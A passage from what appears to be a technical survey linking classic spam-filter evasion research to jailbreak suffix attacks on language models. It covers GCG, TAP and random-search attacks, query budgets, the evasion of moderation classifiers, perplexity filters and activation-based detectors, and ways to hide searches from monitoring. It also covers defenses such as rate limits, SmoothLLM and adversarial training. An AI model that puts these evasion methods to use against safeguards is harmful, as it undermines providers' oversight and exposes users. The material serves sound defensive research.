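Testing only a small part of the vocabulary cut the spammer's median number of queries by a factor of about ten and only slightly increased the number of changes needed to disguise a message. Against naive Bayes, the median number of changes rose from 23 to 31 with the shorter list of random words and to 34 with the list of common ones. Against maximum entropy, it rose from 10 to 12.

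With the full dictionary, this search also takes more queries than Best-N, even though it disguises only one message and Best-N produces a list that works on many. Lowd and Meek designed the search to be easy to analyze rather than to use few queries.

### Filters with curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to a wider class of filters, those for which either the blocked inputs or the accepted inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The class includes linear filters and detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of normal behavior and flag the rest.

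The attacker looks for the smallest change that gets an input past the classifier, without trying to learn where the boundary is. When the set of blocked inputs is convex, the attacker picks a size of change and applies all of it to one feature at a time, in both directions. With 100 features, this takes at most 200 queries. If the classifier blocks all of these inputs, it must also block any change of that size or smaller, even one spread across several features, because the resulting input lies between inputs it has already blocked. The minimum must then be above the chosen size. If one of the inputs passes, the minimum is no higher than that size. Each round narrows the range until the attacker is as close to the minimum as required. A refined version of this search beats Lowd and Meek's method on linear filters with continuous features. When the set of accepted inputs is convex instead,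 a randomized search works, but the number of queries grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of features.

These results assume that the cost of a disguise is the sum of the costs of its separate changes. If the attacker measures cost as straight-line distance instead, the picture changes completely. For a convex blocked set, Nelson and colleagues proved that in the worst case, getting within a factor of 1 + ε takes at least

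[(1 + ε)² ÷ ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2) ÷ 2) queries,

where D is the number of features. To get within a factor of two, an attacker facing 100 features would need about 1.3 million queries, and one facing 1,000 features would need more than 10⁶². Whether a classifier is cheap to evade can therefore depend on what the attacker minds changing as much as on the classifier.

### Why the guarantees don't cover a language model

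The factor-of-two theorem requires each change to have the same effect regardless of what else is in the message. Otherwise, the attacker couldn't safely replace two weak changes with a strong one. Suffix tokens don't meet this requirement, because replacing one changes the effects of the others.

A threshold on the refusal direction, which is a weighted sum of activations, gives the convex set the theory needs, but an attacker who sends text can't set those activations freely. Nelson and colleagues noted the same obstacle in email, where a spammer who knows which feature values would pass must still write a real message that produces them. For a language model, finding text that produces the required activations is most of the difficulty.

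The theorems also assume a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. A chatbot often chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

Lowd and Meek gave an example of how badly an attacker can do without such assumptions. If a filter accepts only two messages and the attacker already has the one it wants less, it can find the other only by guessing or trying every message. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens, and no theorem rules out a model that only one of them would jailbreak. But an attack can still work without a guarantee of success, as GCG did when it jailbroke Vicuna almost every time.

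### Spreading the cost over many uses

Whether a number of queries is affordable depends on what the attacker will do with the result. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages a reasonable price for a word list that gets 10 million emails past a filter. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 might be too many. The first spammer sends one test message for every hundred emails delivered, and the second sends ten for every account. In general,

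search cost per use = queries × price per query ÷ number of uses.

The same formula applies to a suffix. An attacker who needs a new suffix for a single answer is in a worse position than the spammer with 1,000 accounts, while one who reuses a suffix on hundreds of requests needs very few search queries per request. Few people have millions of harmful questions to ask, but they can share a suffix, so one person's search may serve many others.

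Reusing a suffix can shorten later searches even when it doesn't carry over unchanged. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) started searches on harder requests from suffixes that had worked on easier ones. On Llama 2 7B, this raised the attack success rate on 50 requests from 50% to 100%, as scored by GPT-4, and the searches also progressed faster.

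### Searches on the attacker's own copy

A standard GCG run takes 500 steps and tests 512 candidate suffixes at each step, or 256,000 evaluations in total. This is close to Lowd and Meek's median of 261,000 queries, but the two numbers measure different things. Each GCG evaluation gives the exact loss, which is far more informative than a yes/no answer. More importantly, Zou and colleagues ran GCG on models they had downloaded, so the companies whose chatbots they later attacked saw none of the search.

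A suffix for many requests takes more work to find because the search must test each candidate on every request included so far. With 25 requests, the search could need up to 6.4 million evaluations on each surrogate, though the actual number would be lower because it adds requests gradually. Zou and colleagues tried at most four finished suffixes on each of 388 requests, so a commercial chatbot received at most 1,552 attack prompts, not counting any repeats.

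The attacker uses computing time instead of queries. In Hofer and colleagues' prompt injection experiments, a GCG run for one task tested 256 candidates at each of 800 steps and took about an hour and a half on one high-end GPU. A run for 18 tasks at once took about 22 hours.

### Searches on the target

An attacker can also run a similar search on the target itself if the target returns scores. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) observed in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that GCG needs the model's weights only to make its shortlist of swaps. They therefore made the shortlist with a surrogate and sent only the best candidates to the target.

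Querying the target made a large difference when the task was to make a model output an exact harmful string. With the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as the surrogate and the 7-billion version as the target, transfer alone produced none of the strings, but 38.8% were produced when the attacker could also query the target. On a version of GPT-3.5, the attack produced 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and 86% for at most 20 cents. Its budget there was roughly 650 queries per string, far fewer than for the open models.

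The low price depended heavily on a good starting point. The opening prompt already produced more than a quarter of the strings, so those needed no search. When Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens instead, the attack succeeded on only two of the first 20 strings.

Hayase and colleagues also attacked OpenAI's moderation model, which scores text for harmful content and, like a spam filter, writes no answer. They used 20 harmful texts to search for a single suffix that would stop the model from flagging any text, then tested it on 554 others.

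| Suffix length | Texts scored during the search | New texts that escaped a flag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 64,000 | 99.2 |
| 5 tokens | 1,280,000 | 94.8 |

The model failed to flag about 34% of the texts even without a suffix. Shorter suffixes took more queries to find, as shorter padding did in the spam experiments. The 20-token search took about as many queries as Best-N's, but the comparison is weak because the moderation model returned scores, while the spam filters gave only yes/no answers.

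Finding a suffix for a single text took far fewer queries. After 320 queries, 20-token suffixes worked on 91% of the texts against OpenAI's model and on 87% against Llama Guard, an open safety classifier.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used a random search that needed no surrogate or gradients. It changed a few neighboring tokens at a time and kept the change if it made a word such as "Sure" more likely at the start of the reply. The search used at most 10,000 steps per attempt and ten attempts per request, and one attempt was usually enough. Combined with a handwritten prompt and reused suffixes, it reached success rates of 96% on GPT-4 Turbo and 100% on GPT-4o, compared with 28% and 72% for the handwritten prompts alone. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how resistant current models are.

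Hayase and colleagues improved the way GCG chooses which position to change, and their version without gradients was still about 30% more efficient than the original. Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens, and the attack succeeded about 33% of the time on two groups of tasks, compared with 25% for ordinary GCG. The main benefit of having the weights may be that attackers can test as many candidates as they like without anyone noticing.

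### What each answer reveals

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put a general lower limit on the number of queries. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden fact, such as whether a prompt will succeed, and measure how many bits of information about it each reply gives away. Their formula is

number of queries ≥ log₂(1 ÷ ε) ÷ bits per query,

where ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. With ε at 1% and a leak of 0.01 bits per query, the attacker would need about 660 queries. A leak ten times as large would cut this to 66.

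The formula can't be a strict limit. If the hidden fact is a yes or a no and one reply reveals it, the attacker has learned one bit and needs no more queries, yet the formula requires about seven for a 1% chance of failure. It also partly describes the wrong task, since someone looking for a suffix has to find an input that works, not just learn whether a given one does.

In experiments on seven models, attacks that adjusted to the replies needed about 1,000 queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about 100 when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's reasoning. These figures cover jailbreaks and attempts to extract hidden instructions and deleted knowledge. The searches stopped at 2,000 queries, so they can't show how many a harder target would take. Attacks that used a prewritten series of paraphrases and ignored the replies needed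 far more queries and gained much less from extra information. This fits the spam results, where feedback helped only a spammer who used it to choose the next test.

Lowd and Meek gave their attacker the least informative kind of feedback they could, a spam filter's yes/no answer, which reveals at most one bit. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues later found in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that yes/no answers are also enough to get past deployed safeguard classifiers.

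### When sentences beat tokens

An attacker can also use fewer queries by making better guesses. In TAP, one language model writes candidate attacks, a second scores the target's responses, and the first revises its most promising attempts. Hofer and colleagues compared TAP with GCG for prompt injection on Qwen3-4B.

| Attack | Success on one task (%) | Success across tasks (%) | Hours per run, one task | Hours per run, many tasks |
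|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 44.6 | 45.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| GCG | 23.0 | 24.1 | 1.5 | 21.9 |

TAP used only the target's responses, while GCG had full access to the target's weights. TAP's settings also limited it to roughly a hundred candidates per task, compared with GCG's 204,800. The hours are less comparable, because TAP used GPT-5 to write the attacks and GPT-5 mini to score the responses, and both ran on OpenAI's computers.

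Much of TAP's advantage came from what the model writing the attacks had already learned. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to write the attacks as well, success across tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. Lowd and Meek had suggested using prior knowledge on a much smaller scale, with a spammer saving queries by testing only the words that looked best and worst in public collections of text.

The result doesn't show that TAP is generally better than GCG. In figures that Andriushchenko and colleagues quote from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, GCG beat TAP on two Llama 2 models, by 30% to 14% on the 13-billion-parameter version and by 38% to 13% on the largest. TAP won by 61% to 6% on a model that its developers had trained to resist GCG. *PAL* (2024) reports that a token search guided by a surrogate model beat TAP on GPT-3.5 Turbo by 74% to 58% at half the cost. Prompt injection may suit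 TAP especially well, since a plausible instruction can work on a model that wouldn't refuse the task itself.

The comparison is still relevant to whether an attacker would use suffixes. An attacker who can send a target a hundred well-written prompts has little reason to send it a hundred thousand strings of gibberish unless the prompts fail.

### Raising the price of queries

The fees for a long search can be trivial. Davies and colleagues spent about $330 on 660,000 queries to Anthropic's classifiers and $210 on 800,000 queries to OpenAI's. A provider who wants to deter such a search has to add obstacles other than fees.

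The simplest defense is a rate limit. If each account could send 1,000 queries a day, 660,000 queries would take one account almost two years. An attacker with 100 accounts would need less than a week, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. A rate limit also does little against TAP or a suffix that already works, because neither needs many queries.

Account bans suit this problem because they penalize failed queries, and an attacker has to make many of those to find a weakness. Lowd and Meek's First-N attack tests words on a message that the filter already blocks, so every unhelpful word produces another blocked message. Davies and colleagues' searches also raised many flags, which would probably have led to bans if their accounts had not been exempt. Suppose half of 660,000 queries raised a flag and the provider closed an account after 100 flags. The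 attacker would go through 3,300 accounts, which would take far more than $330 in money or effort.

Davies and colleagues also recommend monitoring queries in batches, since their attack is hard to stop by judging each interaction separately. An attacker who is searching sends long runs of nearly identical inputs, and this pattern may stand out even when no single input does. Nelson and colleagues noted that their own algorithms save queries by starting every test from the message the attacker wants to send, but that this also makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer. A stealthier attacker could, with some extra effort, mix in harmless requests or divide the search among accounts.

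Monitoring also produces false positives. A company that runs the same prompt on thousands of documents sends long runs of similar inputs, as an attacker does, and a researcher who studies hate speech may set off many flags. A provider that closed accounts too readily would lose legitimate customers, much as a strict spam filter blocks legitimate mail.

Providers can also reveal less about token probabilities. Hayase and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 using features of OpenAI's interface that let them work out the probability of any token. OpenAI changed those features in March 2024, which made the attack much more expensive. Anthropic did not reveal token probabilities at all, so Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run their random search on Claude. They tried other methods instead, including suffixes they had found on GPT-4. Combined with their handwritten prompt, these suffixes worked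 for all 50 requests on Claude 3 Sonnet and for none on Claude 3 Opus.

Attackers who can't query the target cheaply can use surrogates instead, where none of these measures applies. Hayase and colleagues warned, conversely, that a defense which only stops transfer will fail against someone who can query the target. A commercial provider therefore has to worry about both routes, although newer models have so far resisted most strings found on small open ones. The developer of an open-weight model can't charge for queries or count them, because attackers can run the whole search on their own computers.

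## Detecting added text and giving noisy answers

In 2005, Lowd and Meek considered two ways for a filter to resist good words and doubted both. The filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the words in plausible text by searching the internet for paragraphs that contain many of them or by having a language model write sentences that include them. The filter could give some wrong answers at random to confuse a spammer who sends test messages, but the spammer could repeat each test and average out the errors. Researchers have since tried versions of both ideas against jailbreak suffixes.

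### How a perplexity filter works

A typical GCG suffix resembles a list of unrelated words, and a language model can measure how unlikely such a list is. The perplexity of a text with n tokens is

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n],

where each p is the probability the model gives to a token after seeing the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold.

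Because the formula averages over the whole prompt, a long request can hide a strange ending. If 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 are followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 60. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches, often ten tokens long, and blocking the prompt if any stretch is too improbable.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both versions of the filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), soon after GCG appeared. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plain harmful requests, so those requests passed the filter and the model had to refuse them. On five open models, the windowed filter caught every GCG suffix, and the simpler filter missed 1% of them on one model and none on the other four.

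The filters also flagged harmless prompts. On average, the simpler filter flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one 9%, with a high of 16% when Guanaco calculated the perplexity. Jain and colleagues thought dropping one harmless request in ten would be untenable. They suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

### Optimizing against the filter

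An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and probable. Jain and colleagues did this by changing GCG's loss to

loss = (1 − α) × loss for the agreeing opening + α × loss for perplexity,

where α sets how much the search cares about perplexity. As they raised α, the attack's success rate soon fell below that of the plain request. At α = 0.1 the attack still worked some of the time, and the best length was ten tokens.

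| Suffix length | Attack success rate (%) | Passed the windowed filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32 | 17 |
| 10 tokens | 52 | 32 |
| 5 tokens | 34 | 27 |

This surprised people who knew the research on images, where an optimizer would be expected to meet both goals easily. Jain and colleagues left open whether the filter was strong or the optimizers for text were weak.

Later work suggests that the optimizers were weak. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a simpler filter that scores each pair of neighboring tokens by how often it occurs in a trillion tokens of text. They set it to pass 99.9% of ordinary text, and it stopped almost all unadapted suffixes from GCG and from the random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attacks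 to consider only token swaps that would pass the filter, instead of balancing that goal against jailbreaking the model.

On average across ten open models, the random search's success rate fell only from 89% without the filter to 82% with it, and GCG's fell from 28% to 24%. Three attacks designed to produce readable text did worse, at 10% to 19%. The random search also puts a handwritten template around the request, so its success isn't due to the suffix alone.

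The same random search also got past filters of the kind Jain and colleagues had tested. On Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 62% of 50 requests against both a language model's perplexity filter and a filter based on token pairs, compared with 90% without a filter. The main difference between the two filters was computation, since getting past the language model's filter took about seven times as much as attacking without one. Boreiko and colleagues argue that a filter can look strong merely because researchers lack the computation to attack it properly.

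A stricter threshold, which passed only 95% of ordinary text, made the attack less effective. The random search had trouble exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B, but a provider using this threshold would reject far more normal input. Even the lenient threshold rejects many requests in some languages other than English. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests and found that the filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions, 29% of the German ones and none of the Chinese ones, compared with 0.3% in English. The requests were harmful, but the filter was reacting to unfamiliar token pairs, so it would presumably reject harmless Finnish just as often.

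### Suffixes that read like ordinary text

Other attackers avoid gibberish. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes suffixes that average about three tokens and can be ordinary phrases. A windowed perplexity filter almost always blocks strings of symbols but never flags the fluent suffixes. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports suffixes whose perplexity overlaps that of normal instructions, so a filter tuned to catch GCG isn't enough to stop them. Scoring the suffix separately from the request could help a filter catch some of the suffixes it now misses.

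An attacker can also do without a suffix. *LatentBreak* (2025) replaces words in the request while keeping its meaning. A windowed filter reduced the success rates of several suffix attacks, including GCG, to near zero, but LatentBreak kept a substantial success rate on every open model in the comparison.

Lowd and Meek's suggestion that a language model could write the disguise has also held up, at least in part. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026), a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of real users' prompts caught every successful attack prompt from a random method but missed a third of those from a language model.

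People can write fluent attacks too. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 public jailbreak prompts, mostly role-play and invented scenarios, and ran them on six recent open models. A perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds.

The 2005 prediction about disguise was therefore right, but disguise is harder for a suffix than for a list of good words. A spammer can find the good words first and write the sentences later, because a linear filter ignores context. Surrounding a suffix's tokens with new text may ruin their effect, so the attacker has to look for fluent text from the start, which leaves far fewer candidates.

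Disguising a suffix as fluent text also works only against a filter based on style. *Logit-Gap Steering* reports tests with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that checks whether the model's answer is harmful. The classifier blocked 52% to 56% of attacks, whether or not the suffix was fluent.

### Cutting the suffix out

A provider can remove the suffix from a suspicious prompt and send the rest to the model instead of rejecting the whole prompt. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) does this with two small models. One splits the prompt into sentence-like segments, and the other classifies each segment as normal or adversarial. The program deletes the adversarial segments, and the aligned model should then refuse the harmful request that remains.

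The classifier was trained on about 419,000 suffixes from GCG and AmpleGCG, a family of language models that write suffixes. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of 20 AmpleGCG suffixes jailbroke the model.

| Target | Without the filter (%) | With the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, newer suffix generator | 93.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1 | 16.9 |
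| GPT-4, newer suffix generator | 18.4 | 3.9 |

The paper's abstract reports a figure below 4%, but this doesn't hold for GPT-3.5. In one failure on that model, the filter removed most of the suffix but left two harmless-looking words, which were enough for the attack to succeed.

The filter also worked against attacks that repeat the request or the suffix to get past perplexity filters. Two of these attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5 about 80% of the time without the filter and 16% to 18% of the time with it. But the main experiments didn't test suffixes optimized against the classifier, and the test suffixes came from the same family of generators as the training data. The results show that a classifier can recognize a known kind of suffix, which is much easier than recognizing one designed to fool it.

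The filter needs only about 1.7 GB of additional GPU memory, but it can damage ordinary prompts by deleting parts of them. Khachaturov and Mullins describe the effect on standard tests as minimal. That is true of most of the tests, but one language-understanding score fell by 5.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.9% for Mistral 7B.

### Detectors that look inside the model

A provider with access to the model's activations can check them for signs of a jailbreak. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several such detectors against an attacker who knew everything about them. The attacker used Jain and colleagues' form of loss, with a penalty for being detected in place of the perplexity term.

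This time the combined search worked well. HiddenDetect, a detector that compares the prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusals, caught 83% of ordinary GCG attacks, but only 4% of the adapted ones on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. On average across four existing detectors, 60% of attacks on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MTK, did much better. It checks how close the prompt's activations are to those of known harmless prompts at each layer, and looks for unusual changes between layers. Only 17% of adapted attacks on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna succeeded without being caught. But the detector ranks prompts by distance, which gives GCG no gradient to follow, so the attacker had to optimize a substitute. A better substitute might raise these rates.

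They also measured false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods. A pharmacist's legitimate email about Viagra poses a similar problem for a spam filter, because it contains words that the filter has learned to associate with spam. The table covers five of the detectors, including SmoothLLM, which randomly changes the prompt and is discussed later in this section.

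| Detector | What it examines | GCG attacks caught (%) | Ordinary prompts flagged (%) | Harmless but sensitive prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | A second language model's opinion | 99 | 4 | 55 |
| HSF | Activations in the last layer | 38 | 5 | 32 |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to refusals | 83 | 5 | 6 |
| SmoothLLM | Replies to altered copies | 95 | 6 | 4 |
| MTK | Changes across layers | 95 | 5 | 2 |

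SelfDefend looked the best of these on ordinary prompts but flagged more than half of the sensitive ones, which a provider that tested only ordinary prompts would miss. Adding sensitive prompts to its training examples reduced that share to 26%. MTK had an advantage here because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts came from the same collection as the sensitive test prompts.

### Random errors in the verdict

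A simple calculation illustrates Lowd and Meek's objection to noisy answers. Suppose a filter gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, at random. A spammer who sends each test message five times and takes the majority verdict will be wrong less than 1% of the time. The First-N attack on naive Bayes would then take about 15,400 queries instead of 3,083, while the filter would misjudge a tenth of everyone's mail.

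They also considered adding noise only to messages near the threshold. This would leave most mail unaffected, but it could help the spammer. If a message passes on three tries out of ten, the spammer can tell that it must be close to the threshold, which a consistent yes/no answer would not have revealed.

A more sophisticated approach is to train two filters and pick one at random for each message. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out when this helps. They considered an attacker who studies past verdicts and then designs a message to fool one of the two filters. If D is the share of messages on which the filters disagree, and the defender picks each filter half the time, then

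chance of success = ½ + ½ × (1 − D) = 1 − D ÷ 2.

The first half is the chance that the defender picks the filter the attacker prepared for. Otherwise, the message still gets through unless the two filters disagree about it. If the defender favored either filter, the attacker would target that one, so equal odds are best for the defender even if one filter is more accurate.

The benefit is small when both filters are good. If each is wrong on 5% of messages, they can disagree on at most 10%, and the attacker still succeeds at least 95% of the time. In experiments with email, splitting the features between two filters made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage faded with more training data because they became more alike.

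This result applies to targeted attacks. Vorobeychik and Li found that against indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of messages, the defender should usually use only the more accurate filter. Ordinary spam and suffixes that many people share are closer to this case. A suffix optimized for one request is closer to a targeted attack, where randomizing should help.

But the formula covers a single try, and someone attacking a chatbot can send the same prompt again. If a suffix fools one of two filters and the provider picks between them at random each time, an attacker has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. Lowd and Meek's point that repetition defeats random errors applies here.

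### Random changes to the prompt

SmoothLLM uses randomness in a different place. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that GCG suffixes are fragile, and that changing a tenth of a suffix's characters usually stops it from working. Their defense has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt, typically up to 20.
2. Change a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
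3. Run every copy through the model and judge whether each reply is a jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote, and return one of the replies on the winning side.

Lowd and Meek's noisy filter reaches the right verdict but sometimes reports the wrong one, so an attacker can recover the right verdict by repeating the test. SmoothLLM instead adds noise to several copies of the prompt and gives a reply that matches how the model responded to most of them. An attacker who sends the same suffix many times therefore learns only how the defended model usually responds, which is with a refusal if most of the altered copies lead to refusals.

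The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single altered copy. If each of ten copies has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, the vote defeats it 99.4% of the time, counting a tie as a refusal. If each has only a 30% chance, the vote defeats the attack 15% of the time, which is worse than using one altered copy.

GCG suffixes are a favorable case. With more than six copies of the prompt, each with randomly replaced characters, their success rate dropped from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Robey and colleagues also derived a formula for the chance of stopping an attack, but its guarantee depends on the assumption that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters change.

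Short, fluent suffixes are a problem for SmoothLLM. The suffixes in the Llama 2 tests averaged 95 characters, so changing 10% of the prompt altered nine or ten of them. A three-word phrase might have only one or two characters changed, and a model can usually still interpret a phrase with a typo. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* reports that its short phrases survive in most of the altered copies. Fluency alone is not enough, since an earlier method with fluent 20-token suffixes fell to a 1% success rate under SmoothLLM.

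### Adaptive tests of SmoothLLM

GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly because SmoothLLM's random character changes and vote have no gradient. Robey and colleagues instead attacked a substitute that adds noise to tokens, then tried the resulting suffixes on the real defense. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes, which might mean that SmoothLLM is robust or that the substitute was a poor surrogate. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defenses they tested, which is a reason not to rely on a designer's own adaptive test.

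The tests of a later defense leave a similar gap. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) argues that only attacks that don't need the model's internals can adapt to a defense without gradients, and its adaptive test uses PAIR, which rewrites the request in readable language. A random search over tokens doesn't need gradients either, and it would be a more demanding test because it was the strongest attack on perplexity filters once Boreiko and colleagues had adapted it. In Robey and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM reduced this attack's success to near zero, but the suffixes hadn't been adapted to SmoothLLM.

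SmoothLLM may not help against fluent prompts. In Pratap and colleagues' tests, the average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defense and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. On one model, Phi-4, it rose from 24% to 38%, which they attributed to SmoothLLM. This attribution is uncertain, because Phi-4's rate also fell from 24% to 11% under the perplexity filter, which had flagged nothing. Something other than the defenses, perhaps randomness in the replies, must have affected the results.

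SmoothLLM's main drawback is the extra computation. With ten copies, the model has to generate ten replies to every prompt, including the harmless ones. Robey and colleagues point out that this is still far less computation than a standard GCG search, but an attacker needs only one search to find a reusable suffix, while the provider has to run the extra copies on every request. Using two copies is a compromise that takes less computation, and it cut GCG's success to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2.

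The altered text also makes the model's answers worse. With 20 copies and only 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Heavier changes make the answers even worse. They can also make the defense look less effective than it is, because some models replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several automated judges counted that reply as a successful jailbreak.

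## Defenses trained on expected attacks

A defender can also predict how attackers will change their inputs and build that prediction into the filter. Dalvi and colleagues did this for naive Bayes, as the operator's reply to the spammer in their game. For each incoming message, their adversary-aware filter calculates the probability that a spammer produced it by disguising a different message.

### A filter that expects disguises

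An ordinary naive Bayes filter compares how probable a message is among spam with how probable it is among legitimate mail. Spammers can change only the first probability, since they don't write the legitimate mail. The adversary-aware filter therefore keeps the second and replaces the first with

P(x′ | spam after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would send as x′.

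The sum includes x′ itself only if the spammer would have left it unchanged, either because it already passes the filter or because disguising it would not be worthwhile.

Suppose a linguistics mailing list gets as much spam as legitimate mail. With a false positive penalty of 10, the payoffs in the experiments imply that the operator should block a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. The table gives invented frequencies, per billion messages of each kind, for two versions of a message. The easiest way for the spammer to disguise the plain version is to add the word "linguistics".

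| Version | Legitimate mail | Spam before disguise | Spam after disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| With "linguistics" | 10 | 1 | 81 |

The ordinary filter uses the frequencies before disguise, so it blocks the plain version and passes the one with "linguistics". The adversary-aware filter uses the last column and blocks the version with "linguistics", at odds of 8.1 to 1. It passes the plain version because a spammer playing the best strategy would never send it.

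Checking every possible original would take far too long, but Dalvi and colleagues proved a result that shortens the search. If a message is the easiest disguise for some original, it is also the easiest disguise for any version of that original with some of the changes already made. Otherwise, the spammer could have made those changes and then switched to an easier disguise. The filter can therefore test single changes first and rule out any combination that includes a change that fails on its own. Counting only the originals that differ from the message by one change worked well in practice, and the filter took less than five milliseconds per message.

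The table gives the number of spam messages that each filter missed, out of 481.

| False positive penalty | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, added words | Adversary-aware, added words | Ordinary, synonyms | Adversary-aware, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 | 481 | 93 | 408 | 164 |
| 100 | 124 | 481 | 123 | 413 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 481 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

The new filter completely undid the attack that added words to spam. At the lowest penalty, it missed 93 spam messages, while the ordinary filter missed all 481. It also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Accounting for disguises also reduces false positives, because a message that looks like plain spam is probably legitimate, since a spammer would have disguised it.

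The filter recovered only part of the loss when the spammer swapped synonyms. In both cases, it was also prepared for the kind of change the spammer made. The experiments did not test a filter prepared for added words against a spammer who swapped synonyms.

### What the spammer isn't supposed to know

Lowd and Meek objected that this spammer knows everything about the filter except the adjustment. In the invented example, a spammer who learns about the adjustment can send the plain message without disguising it, and it will pass. The experiments couldn't reveal this weakness, because all the spam in them came from a spammer who behaved as the filter expected. An operator could block every message that either the original or the adjusted filter blocks, but a spammer who knew that would look for a disguise that gets past both.

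In later models, the attacker sees the finished filter. In a Stackelberg game, a model from economics, a leader commits to a move and a follower observes it before responding. Brückner and Scheffer applied this game to prediction in 2011. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) describes their model as one in which the defender minimizes the filter's loss on data that the attacker has changed to his greatest advantage.

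Suppose one filter stops 95% of today's spam but only 20% once spammers have studied it, while another stops 85% today and 60% once they have studied it. An operator who has to choose a filter before spammers adapt should choose the second, even though it stops less of today's spam.

These models address only half of the objection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) explains that Brückner and Scheffer's attacker knows everything about the filter, but their defender also knows the attacker's exact costs and possible moves. A defender who overlooks a possible move may choose the wrong filter. The order of play also varies between models. In a 2012 model, both sides move at once, and *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) describes models of adversarial training in which the attacker moves first.

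### Training a model on suffixes

In adversarial training, the developer of a neural network searches for an attack on the current model, adjusts the model to resist it, and repeats. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) proves that the solution to the adversarial training problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium, and therefore the best defense available within a given class of networks against input changes of a limited size.

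Research on adversarial images usually limits how far an attacker may change each pixel. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no comparable limit, because any text that gets a harmful answer counts. A developer can train a model against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but an attacker doesn't have to use a suffix.

For a language model, the developer typically minimizes

α × loss on attacked requests + (1 − α) × loss on ordinary requests,

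where the first loss is −log P(refusal | harmful request and suffix). The suffix comes from GCG, and the training makes a refusal more likely with that suffix in place. The second loss keeps the model useful. Without it, the model could learn to refuse everything.

Early attempts at this had disappointing results, partly because GCG is so slow. *HarmBench* (2024) put the time for a single attack on a 7-billion-parameter model at 20 minutes. Its own method, R2D2, therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them as training goes on:

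1. Pick eight attacks from the pool and run five steps of GCG on each, against the current model.
2. Adjust the model to make the agreeing reply less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training it on ordinary conversations.
3. After every 50 rounds, restart a fifth of the pool.

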